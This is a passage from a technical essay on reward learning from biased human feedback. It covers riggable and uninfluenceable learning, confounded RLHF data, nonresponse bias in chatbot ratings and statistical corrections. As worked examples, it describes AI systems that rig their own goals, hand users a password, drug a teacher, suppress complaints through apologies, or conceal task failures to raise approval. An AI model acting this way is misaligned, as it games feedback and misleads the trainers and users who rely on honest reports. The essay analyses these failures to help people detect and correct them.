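That second case is influenceable. If it weren't, there would be a fixed probability that banking is the right goal in the world where the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking while that world is still possible, so the probability must be 1. But a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine while that world is still possible, so the same probability must also be 0, which is a contradiction.

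If the child knows that the parents disagree and how, it simply picks its own goal. It asks the mother and collects 10 points.

Riggable learning can also lead an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty, meaning that it chooses an option that scores worse under every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point under either goal. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker beat 1 point as a doctor, even though asking the father would have scored higher under both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the best policy to make one.

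A process can also look like careful learning and still be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay introducing the paper, describes an AI that must find out whether people want cake or death. One of two guards always tells the truth, and the AI must work out which one and then accept that guard's answer. In the example, the AI is 98% sure that the red guard is the truthful one, must accept that guard's answer once it is 99% sure, and expects the answer to be inconvenient. It therefore does best by walking away before it reaches 99%.

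### What unriggable learning still permits

Unriggability fixes only the average of the goals the agent might end up with. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how weak this constraint can be. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance of ending up with "white wins" as the goal is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

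A preference log can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a system swapped the labels of newcomers and regulars. The overall share would still be 55%, but a trainer who then gave each group its apparent favourite would please 25% of users instead of 75%.

Unriggable learning is nevertheless close to uninfluenceable learning in one formal sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected reward function after every history and predicts the same observations, so the same behaviour is optimal for both. The construction may need a larger set of environments, including some that *Learning and manipulating learning* describes as "impossible". It may also need odd reward functions that neither parent recommended. In the version with four equally likely combinations of the parents' answers, the reward function for the world where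 both say "banker" becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Where they disagree, it is an even mixture of the two rewards. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell those worlds apart, and the average over them is exactly the banker's reward, so the child's best behaviour is the same as in the original process.

The equivalence can also fail when the child gains extra information. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* replaces the parents' separate opinions with a single hidden answer, which the child hears from whichever parent it asks. If disagreement is equally likely in either direction, the two set-ups give every history the same probability. But only the single-answer version is sure to stay unriggable when the child learns more. Suppose the child overhears that its mother favours banking. In the single-answer version, it now knows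 what either parent will say, so its choice of whom to ask makes no difference to the answer. With separate opinions, asking the mother is worth 10 points and asking the father 5.5 on average, so the process has become riggable. The only change is that the child learned something its prior had left out. A system that knows more about its users than the trainer does is in the same position.

### Learning from answers the agent did not influence

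Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process, and illustrate it with an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the reward was written an hour ago, the agent cannot influence its goal. If it will be written an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. But if the goal is the reward that *would have been* written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a note, because its own note is no evidence of what people would have written.

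Formally, the designer picks a default policy and defines the reward function by the answers that the default would have produced:

P(reward function | environment) = Σ P(history | default policy, environment) × P(reward function | history),

with the sum over histories. This depends on the environment alone, so learning it is uninfluenceable.

They tested the idea in a four-by-three grid. Money, worth 10 points if the goal is banking, lies one step north of the agent. A stethoscope, worth 1 point if the goal is medicine, lies one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. Each turn subtracts 0.1 points, and an agent that asks neither parent keeps a goal split equally between banking and medicine. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever she would say. They trained a standard agent and a counterfactual one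 1,000 times for each prior.

| Agent's prior | What the standard agent does | Its expected reward on its own terms | Its expected reward if the mother is right | Counterfactual agent's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
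| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The case where both parents say "doctor" is the most worrying. The standard agent can already predict this answer from its prior, but its goal changes only if it asks, so it never asks. When the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", the standard agent wastes four turns getting an answer it could predict, because only an answer it actually receives affects its goal.

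The results illustrate the theory but don't test whether the remedy is practical. The mother is right only because the experimenters made her the default, and the scores would have been different if they had chosen the father. The counterfactual agent also has a prior that contains the truth. A developer has to estimate what people would have said under a default policy, and those labels are missing too. A developer can get some of them by leaving a random share of questions to a fixed rule that the system can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so its designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

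### Unriggable is not the same as ignorable

Ignorability concerns whether a trainer can leave selection out of the analysis and still infer the right preferences, while unriggability concerns whether the system's choices can shift the result the trainer should expect. The two properties coincide when people's preferences are fixed, the trainer updates by Bayes' rule with a correct model, and the system chooses its questions using only the log. The trainer's posterior then has the form of the uninfluenceable formula, with preferences as part of the environment. For example, suppose the trainer starts out believing that every approval rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the expected rate is 50%. One thumbs-up would raise the expected rate to 67%, and one thumbs-down would lower it to 33%. The trainer considers these two answers equally likely, so the average stays at 50% whether or not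 the system asks.

Both properties fail when selection is hidden. A trainer who thinks all users are alike expects the same estimate whomever the system asks, but someone who can tell newcomers from regulars expects 75% or 35%, depending on whom it asks. A trainer can therefore correctly prove that a process is unriggable under their own prior, even though the system has enough information to rig it.

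In other cases, the selection is ignorable but the process is still riggable. A team that stops collecting votes after a thumbs-up bases that decision only on the log, so the selection is ignorable, but stopping early inflates the average. The process is therefore riggable if the trainer adopts raw averages. It is also riggable if the trainer fits Bradley–Terry scores to preferences that run in a cycle, because the mix of questions then determines the ranking.

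A process can also be unriggable and still wrong. When medical experts write most of the prompts on niche topics, the log misrepresents everyone else, but the system can't shift the estimate if nothing it does affects who writes. In the extreme case, a trainer who fixes the reward function in advance and ignores all feedback has an uninfluenceable process that learns nothing.

Rigging also includes changing the answers themselves. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can only check passwords, it cannot influence what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if it can also talk to users, it has a reason to give them the password while nominally asking for it.

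Even an uninfluenceable process doesn't protect the people who give the feedback. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, one reader imagines a reward function, fixed from the start, that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. The agent can't alter that function, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent would still gain by drugging the teacher. The reader concludes that this line of mathematics is probably a dead end without further constraints. That seems too harsh, since a guarantee that the agent can't choose its own goal is worth having, although the term "uninfluenceable" suggests broader protection than the definition provides.

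### When users do the selecting

Much hidden selection comes from users, who decide what to ask about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in two parts, to measure how much this damages reward models. Labellers judged which of two answers was more helpful in one part and which was more harmless in the other, where many prompts try to provoke bad behaviour. A labeller's objective was therefore correlated with the type of prompt. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels for the missing objective, so every pair had labels for both.

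Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the objective matched the prompt type ranged from 50%, which means no confounding, to 100%. They tested the reward models on both matched and crossed pairs of objective and prompt type, such as a person who values helpfulness judging a prompt from the harmlessness part of the data. The basic model received the objective as an extra input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective, and its training also discouraged internal representations that revealed which objective went with a prompt.

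| Training pairs whose objective matches the prompt type | Basic model: matched test pairs | Basic model: crossed test pairs | Adversarial model: matched test pairs | Adversarial model: crossed test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. As confounding grows, accuracy rises on matched pairs and falls on crossed ones, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would think the model had improved.

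These models were given the confounder, since every training example stated the labeller's objective. With complete confounding they still did little better than chance on crossed pairs, because no training example showed a labeller whose objective was helpfulness judging the other kind of prompt. Logging the hidden variable restores unconfoundedness but not positivity. The adversarial method helped only while some crossed examples remained. Chatbot logs rarely state the user's objective, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons or inferring objectives from context and earlier conversations.

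A system could produce a similar problem just by choosing which pairs to show. In another of their experiments, a synthetic judge's preferences depended on both truthfulness and instruction-following, and the training pairs varied in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. The reward model trained on pairs with no correlation was right about 64.5% of test pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. With a correlation of 0.9, it was right about 57.8%. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback, the public dataset from which the pairs came.

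Recommender systems have their own version of this problem, because many begin by asking new users what they like. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, found no public data on such questions, so they simulated it. They used Yahoo's music ratings, which cover 15,400 users and 1,000 songs and include a separate set of ratings for randomly chosen songs. They grouped the songs into artificial topics and converted the song ratings into topic ratings. With 25 topics, a standard model that ignored the selection had a mean squared error of 2.56 on the unbiased test data. Weighting by inverse propensity reduced the error to 1.08, but the score for ranking the top three topics rose only from 0.746 to 0.751, where 1 is perfect.

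In a fully synthetic version, Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly a rating's value affected whether it was recorded. When the effect was strongest, weighting reduced the error from 1.40 to 0.81 and improved the ranking. When most ratings were recorded at random, weighting still reduced the error but made the ranking slightly worse. The larger gains may not carry over to real training, because correct weights require the probability of seeing each rating. If that probability depends on the rating itself, ordinary logs don't contain it, whereas researchers running a simulation know it because they wrote the rule for which ratings are recorded.

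### Selective labels and varied decision-makers

Courts and banks have long had a similar problem, known as selective labels. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if a loan officer approves the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant returns only if a judge grants bail. The officer or judge may have noticed things that are not in the record. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, studied how accurate and how fair a prediction rule can be at once. The data determine that trade-off exactly if outcomes are missing at random given the record and everyone has a real chance of selection. They give only a range if nothing is known about the selection.

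A system that decides whom to ask is in the loan officer's position. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the differences between officers' decisions. One officer might approve an applicant whom another would reject, so if cases are assigned to officers at random, these differences carry information about the missing outcomes. In causal inference, this assignment is called an instrument because it changes who gets a label but has no other connection to what the label would be.

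Suppose a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of its question-choosing system. The cautious version asks 50% of newcomers and 10% of regulars to compare the agreeable and blunt answers. The eager version asks 80% of newcomers and 40% of regulars. The log still doesn't record who is a newcomer.

| Per 1,000 users | Labels | Votes for the agreeable answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
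| Cautious version | 300 | 215 | 72% |
| Eager version | 600 | 380 | 63% |
| Difference | 300 | 165 | 55% |

Each version on its own overstates the true share, but the difference between them gets it exactly right. The eager version's extra 300 labels come from 150 newcomers and 150 regulars, which is the mix in the whole population. With R for the response indicator, Y for the label and Z for the version, the general formula is

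share = Cov(R × Y, Z) / Cov(R, Z),

which the trainer computes separately for each value of whatever the log does record. It depends on these assumptions:

- Relevance: the versions ask at different rates.
- Independence: which version a user gets is unrelated to the user's unlogged traits and to how the user would answer. Random assignment ensures this.
- Exclusion: the version affects the recorded label only by deciding whether to ask.
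- Overlap: every kind of user, including kinds the log can't distinguish, has some chance of a question.
- No common effect modifier: hidden traits that affect people's answers are uncorrelated with how much the choice of version changes their chance of a question.

Exclusion is easy to satisfy in lending because an officer's approval reveals whether the borrower repays and, in this model, doesn't affect repayment. It could easily fail for a chatbot, because if the eager version also words its questions more warmly, it may change how people vote as well as how many votes they cast.

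The last assumption is the hardest to defend. It holds if the log contains everything needed to predict the answers, if the hidden traits that affect selection are independent of those that affect answers, or if, as in the example, switching versions adds the same amount to everyone's chance of a question. Suppose instead that the eager version asks 90% of newcomers and still only 10% of regulars. It collects 200 more labels than the cautious one, all from newcomers, and 160 of them favour the agreeable answer. The formula gives 80%, which is wrong even though every other assumption holds. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right if and only if this assumption is true, and they consider it too strong for many applications. Without it, the instrument gives only bounds, which are 38% and 78% in the table's example.

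Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home loans with fully known repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned each case to one at random, and had the officers decide partly on a hidden variable related to repayment. They then deleted the outcomes of the loans the officers rejected. Weighting by the recorded features did about as well as making no correction. The instrument-based methods predicted repayment better, and their advantage grew with the influence of the hidden variable. The method that used only bounds beat the one using the exact formula, even in simulations where the formula's extra assumption was true. They suggest that the formula's ratio is hard to estimate because small errors in its denominator can change the result greatly.

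A developer can arrange random assignment more easily than a court can, but getting versions that differ in the right way is harder. If two versions come from the same underlying model, both may respond to the same unlogged cues, and a setting that makes one version ask more often may mostly add users of the kind it already favoured.

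## When a system affects who gives feedback

Even when a chatbot shows the same thumbs buttons under every message, only a small share of users may click them. Those users are rarely a random sample, and the chatbot's manner can affect which users respond. Recorded approval can therefore change while satisfaction stays the same.

### From satisfaction to recorded approval

Assume for now that everyone who responds gives an honest, well-informed rating, so that the recorded label equals the target judgement. Let s be the share of users who are satisfied, p₊ the probability that a satisfied user responds, and p₋ the probability that a dissatisfied user responds. Then a share s × p₊ of all users leaves a thumbs-up and a share (1 − s) × p₋ leaves a thumbs-down, so

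recorded approval = s p₊ / (s p₊ + (1 − s) p₋).

The relationship is simpler in terms of odds. Dividing the thumbs-up by the thumbs-down gives

recorded odds = s / (1 − s) × p₊ / p₋,

which is the true odds of satisfaction multiplied by the ratio of the two response rates.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users and 70% of them are satisfied. Satisfied users give feedback 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. The developers then release a version that apologises at the first sign of annoyance and offers to try again. Dissatisfied users accept the offer, get another poor answer and give up without leaving feedback, so their response rate falls to 2%.

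| Version | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 10% | 140 | 300 | 32% |
| Apologetic | 2% | 2% | 140 | 60 | 70% |

Measured approval has risen by 38 percentage points, although users are served no better than before. The new figure happens to be correct because satisfied and dissatisfied users now respond at the same rate, but the trainer would be wrong to treat the rise as an improvement. If the apologies cut the response rate of dissatisfied users to 0.5%, measured approval would be 90%.

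Training would strongly favour the apologies. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, the apologetic version earns log 5 more reward, because the ratio of response rates has changed by a factor of 5. With τ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the apologetic style by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

A low response rate does not by itself bias the approval figure. Only 2% of users rate the apologetic version, yet its approval figure is exactly right. If 80% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users responded, the overall response rate would be 68%, but measured approval would be 82% when only 70% of users were satisfied.

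### Who responds

Researchers can easily count the feedback they receive, but to measure the two response rates they also need to know how satisfied the users who gave no feedback are. Few studies have that information.

Voluntary feedback can be very sparse. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's developers. The 372 developers in their sample had about 6,300 conversations with it, containing 36,000 turns. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of the turns and in 2% of the conversations. Nam and colleagues also used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up prompt, and it labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. They suggest that developers often have to point out a problem to get a better answer, but can take a good answer and move on.

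*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar imbalance among the general public. The study used GPT-4 to search 148,715 ChatGPT conversations for remarks showing how users felt, such as thanks or requests for a revision. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which annotated public chat logs by hand, also found frequent negative feedback in later turns and little positive feedback.

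Shi and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to give feedback when they are dissatisfied, which is plausible, but their counts don't establish it. The counts are consistent with 29% of conversations being satisfactory if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to give feedback, and with 67% if dissatisfied users were five times as likely. As evidence, they cite a check of GPT-4's classifications against those of human annotators, which doesn't measure how often either group gives feedback. The check does suggest that the imbalance between dissatisfied and satisfied remarks was larger than in the counts, because GPT-4 caught about 74% of the satisfied remarks and only 48% of the dissatisfied ones.

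A higher share of thumbs-up is just as ambiguous. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave an above-average share of thumbs-up to interactions that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Users may have liked these interactions more, or those who were satisfied may have been more likely to leave feedback.

Some people never enter the feedback channel. The French government runs compar:IA, a public website that works much like Chatbot Arena. By February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the voters are volunteers who tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and similar networks reinforces this. People are also reluctant to enter confidential work because the site publishes prompts. The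 site doesn't record age, profession or education, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population.

### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Meta's experiment with heart reactions, described earlier, shows how training can push a deployed system towards behaviour that attracts responses. Han and colleagues found that users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Training on hearts raised the share of messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% when hearts had a small weight in the reward, and to 2.8% when they had a larger one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting with a farewell.

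A goodbye gives a satisfied reader a natural moment to click the heart without making the answer more useful. But the extra goodbyes can't explain most of the increase in hearts. If "bye" still doubled a message's chance of a heart, they would raise total hearts by about 2%, while the version with the larger weight on hearts received 28% more. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. We can't tell from the number of hearts whether cheerfulness pleased more readers or made pleased readers more likely to click. Scores from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one.

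Some good answers also get few hearts. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even an appropriate one, and the model that predicted hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little success, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

### Correcting for topic

In the earlier example of code answers and personal answers, weighting each topic by its share of all answers gave the true approval rate. Survey researchers call this post-stratification. It works if, within each group, whether people respond is unrelated to how satisfied they are.

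Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this approach on simulated chatbot feedback. Their method converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, then groups nearby vectors into topics. For each topic it counts the interactions, the responses and the positive responses. A hierarchical Bayesian model, which pulls the estimates for topics with little data towards the overall average, then estimates satisfaction in each topic. The overall estimate is

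Σ (topic's share of all interactions) × (estimated satisfaction in that topic).

The test required knowing the true quality of every answer, so they used UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 has scored each answer from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. They sampled 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The method found 18 topics, and they dropped the 49% of interactions that didn't fit any of them. The true satisfaction rate was 62%.

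They then hid the scores and simulated users' responses. In each topic, satisfied users responded at a rate drawn at random between 2% and 12%. The rate for dissatisfied users was that rate multiplied by a factor drawn between 1 and 10. All responses were honest. The table shows how the plain average and four versions of the Bayesian model performed.

| Method | Assumption about response rates | Estimated satisfaction | 95% interval |
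|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the feedback | The same for everyone | 26% | Not given |
| Post-stratification by topic | Differ between topics only | 36% | 33–40% |
| One pair of rates for all topics | Differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users only | 85% | 83–86% |
| A pair of rates for each topic, weak priors | Differ in both ways | 30% | 14–53% |
| A pair of rates for each topic, informed priors | Differ in both ways, within a plausible range | 55% | 38–72% |

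Post-stratification removed only ten points of the plain average's 36-point error. Inverse-propensity weighting with each topic's response rate did about as well, at 38%. Neither method can correct for complaints being more common than praise within a topic. Using one pair of rates for every topic overcorrected, because the simulated rates differed between topics.

### Why many explanations fit the same feedback

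The version with weak priors failed even though its assumptions were realistic. For each topic, it had to estimate three unknowns, s, p₊ and p₋, from only two observed quantities, the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. As Morandi and Viswanathan point out, infinitely many combinations of the three unknowns fit such data equally well.

For example, the apologetic chatbot received 140 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down from 10,000 users, so s × p₊ = 1.4% and (1 − s) × p₋ = 0.6%. Every row below satisfies both equations.

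| Share satisfied | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 92% | 1.5% | 7.6% |

With no assumption about the response rates, satisfaction could be anywhere from 1.4% to 99.4%.

Because so many combinations fit equally well, a trainer can't choose the right correction by checking how well it predicts the feedback. Morandi and Viswanathan compared their models by cross-validation, which scores a model's predictions on data it wasn't fitted to. Post-stratification and the model with informed priors scored almost the same, although the first was wrong by 26 points and the second by 8.

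### What informed priors add

The informed priors fill in the missing information with assumptions about how people respond. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time, with most topics between 4% and 11%, and that dissatisfied users respond about 2.5 times as often, with most topics between 1.4 and 4.6 times. They put no informative prior on satisfaction. They then varied the maximum ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to satisfied users' response rate.

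| Largest factor in the simulation | Error of the plain average | Error with topic weights | Error with informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 11.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36.3 points | 24.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 31.2 points | 12.9 points |

The abstract reports errors of 25 to 43 points for the plain average and 4 to 13 for the informed model. The 25 seems to be a mistake, since the paper's results show an error of 2.5 points for the plain average when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often. In that case the informed model does worse than the plain average, because it corrects for an excess of complaints that isn't there.

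In 50 further simulations with a largest factor of 10, the informed model's 95% interval contained the true value every time, but the intervals were typically 40 points wide and the central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50. Post-stratification gave intervals about 6 points wide, and none contained the true value. These intervals include only the uncertainty that remains if the method's assumption about response rates is correct.

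The test was also favourable to the priors. Morandi and Viswanathan had calibrated the prior on the simulator, and its centre matched the 7% average response rate of simulated satisfied users. A company with real users cannot calibrate its priors this way, so they suggest setting them from the company's dashboard. The operator assumes that about half of users are satisfied, doubles the thumbs-up rate to get p₊, and divides thumbs-down by thumbs-up to get the ratio p₋/p₊. In their example, 5% of interactions receive a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, so p₊ is 10% and the ratio is 2.

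This method largely returns the operator's own assumption. If p₊ is assumed to be 10% and 5% of interactions get a thumbs-up, then s must be 50%, and the assumed p₊ would determine s in the same way for any other dashboard. Morandi and Viswanathan say the reasoning is not circular, because the priors allow for satisfaction between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. But the real deployment they cite had a "recovered true quality" of 83%, which is outside that range, while its feedback gave a quality of 34%. Both figures are the company's own, from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. If a single pair of response rates applied to all its users, a gap that large would require dissatisfied users to respond more than nine times as often as satisfied ones.

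The priors are also unreliable when a system can affect who responds. Morandi and Viswanathan treat response rates as properties of the feedback buttons, and say that the priors carry over to new versions of a model as long as the buttons stay the same. The apologetic chatbot is a counterexample. Suppose its developers had correctly established that dissatisfied users of the original version were five times as likely to respond. Their correction would turn the original 32% into the true 70%. Applied to the new version, the same correction would turn 70% into 92%, and the developers would report a 22-point improvement that had not occurred.

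### Clicks without a negative option

Many products record only positive actions, such as copying or sharing an answer, so silence is as ambiguous as it was with Meta's hearts. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on such data. The method sorts readers into four groups by whether they like the answer and whether they are inclined to act.

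| Group | Likes the answer | Disposed to act | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

A negative and active reader would have copied a good answer but does not copy this one. Only positive and active readers can be identified from the log, so ImplicitRM estimates the probability that a reader who did not copy the answer belongs to each of the other groups.

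It does this with two small neural networks that sit on top of a language model. For each answer, one estimates the probability s that the reader likes it and the other estimates the probability t that the reader acts. The model assumes that liking and acting are independent once the prompt and answer are known, so the probability of a copy is s × t. If there is no copy, the probability that the reader nevertheless liked the answer is

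s(1 − t) / (1 − st).

The first network then trains with copied answers labeled as fully positive. An answer that received no feedback counts as positive with a weight equal to this probability, and as negative with the remaining weight. The second network trains in the same way on whether the reader was inclined to act. The method then recalculates the probabilities and repeats the process.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known ratings and simulated clicks from those ratings. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model explains. The naive method treats every answer without feedback as negative, much as Han and colleagues did with hearts.

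| Dataset | Naive method | Best existing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method was largest when few satisfied readers clicked. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers produced a click and about 0.10 when 90% did. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models for safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one model's safety score was 0.84 with the naive reward model and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

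### What the unbiasedness theorem leaves open

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The proof is sound, but a trainer can't check this condition using clicks alone, because they can be used to estimate only the product of s and t.

Suppose 20% of readers copy a certain kind of answer, and only readers who like it copy it. Perhaps 50% like it and 40% of those copy it, or perhaps 80% like it and 25% of those copy it. The copy rate is 20% either way, but the probability that a reader who didn't copy the answer liked it is 37.5% in the first case and 75% in the second.

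Repeating the training steps doesn't settle the matter. If the networks start from the first account, the average label is 20% × 1 + 80% × 37.5% = 50%, which is the satisfaction rate they started with. If they start from the second, it is 20% × 1 + 80% × 75% = 80%, which again confirms the starting point. In general, whenever s × t matches the observed click rate, the average label is

st + (1 − st) × s(1 − t) / (1 − st) = s,

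so the method has no reason to revise s.

The objective doesn't determine which network represents preference, because the two networks have the same design and swapping s and t leaves the combined training loss unchanged. It therefore can't distinguish an answer that 80% of readers like and 25% are disposed to copy from one that 25% like and 80% are disposed to copy. A trainer could resolve this by assuming which features of an answer affect liking and which affect clicking, but would need evidence other than the clicks to support that assumption.

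The simulated results don't remove this difficulty, because the simulation included nothing like a goodbye or a cheerful tone that draws more clicks from equally satisfied people. Readers who liked an answer always acted, and the rest acted with 50% probability. Wang and colleagues then randomly adjusted the share of liked answers that produced a click, so satisfied readers were equally likely to click whatever the answer's topic or style. The click rate was proportional to satisfaction.

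### Following up the silent users

The most direct remedy is to find out what the silent users think. Survey organisations do this by drawing a random sample of the people who didn't reply and making a greater effort to reach them, for example with reminders, telephone calls or payment. The analyst then combines the two groups:

satisfaction = (share who responded × approval among them) + (share who were silent × approval in the follow-up).

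For the original version of the chatbot, 440 users responded and 9,560 were silent. Of the silent users, 6,860 (71.8%) were satisfied. If the company picks 500 of them at random and all 500 answer, it can expect about 359 to say they were satisfied. The estimate for all users is then 4.4% × 31.8% + 95.6% × 71.8% = 70%, with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. These few hundred answers correct a 38-point error that would remain even after millions more voluntary clicks.

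The follow-up also gives the two response rates. If 70% of the 10,000 users are satisfied, the 140 thumbs-up came from 7,000 satisfied users and the 300 thumbs-down from 3,000 dissatisfied ones, so the rates are 2% and 10%. A second follow-up, after the company released the apologetic version, would find that satisfaction was still about 70% and that dissatisfied users had stopped responding. The company would need to repeat the follow-up for each important update, because an update can change the rates.

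The same answers can go into training. The company picked 500 of the 9,560 silent users for follow-up, so each follow-up label represents about 19 of them, and the trainer can give it that weight. This is a form of inverse-propensity weighting with a propensity the company set itself.

All of this depends on most of the sampled people answering. If only 60% do, the other 40% represent 38% of all users, and without further assumptions the estimate can only narrow satisfaction to a range 38 points wide. A 90% response rate would leave a range of about 10 points. High rates are possible in small trials with committed participants, but would be harder to get from the general public. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes one such small trial, of a genomics assistant, in which eleven participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations, a ratio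 of 86%.

The sample also has to include people who have stopped using the product. Nam and colleagues found that developers who wrote more negative prompts were slightly less likely to return in the following weeks, so a survey shown only to returning users would miss some of the most dissatisfied. Some services can't contact people who have left. Visitors to compar:IA, for example, don't need an account, so its operators would have to survey a random sample of them before they leave.

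If a company can't contact users, it can pay raters to judge a random sample of conversations, including those where the user gave no feedback. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small labelled set like this to measure the error left after a statistical correction. But raters may want different things from an answer than the users did, so their judgements show whether the estimate matches the raters' standards, not whether it matches the users' satisfaction.

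Whichever method a company uses, the system being evaluated should have no part in choosing the sample or asking the questions. A chatbot that conducts its own follow-up could discourage dissatisfied users from answering a second time.

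## When a system changes the feedback people give

Even if every user rates every answer, a system can mislead the trainer by changing the ratings users give. With this kind of label distortion, the log can contain every rating but lack the target judgement for every user.

### Why reweighting fails

Suppose an assistant completes 60% of its tasks. If it succeeds, 90% of users approve, compared with 20% if it fails and admits it, and 85% if it fails and conceals the failure.

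| Behaviour after a failure | Approval from successes | Approval from failures | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 54% | 8% | 62% |
| Conceals it | 54% | 34% | 88% |

Concealment raises approval by 26 percentage points without changing the number of tasks the assistant completes. If the reward is the log-odds of approval and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of concealment by about 3.4 million.

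Inverse-propensity weighting changes nothing here. Everyone responded, so every propensity is 1, every weight is 1, and weighted approval is still 88%. Weighting by topic or type of user doesn't help either, because it changes how much each group counts but leaves the labels within each group unchanged.

A trainer might instead try to work back from approval to success. If s is the success rate and f is the approval rate for failures, then

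recorded approval = 0.9s + f(1 − s).

While the assistant admits its failures, the approval rate for failures, f, is 20%, and 62% overall approval correctly implies 60% success. If a trainer keeps using that value of f after the assistant starts concealing failures, they will read 88% approval as 97% success. A trainer who knew that f had risen to 85% could correct this bias and get 60% again, but concealment also removes most of the information the labels carried. Because successes and failures now earn almost the same approval, a one-point error in measured approval shifts the estimated success rate by 20 points, compared with 1.4 points before.

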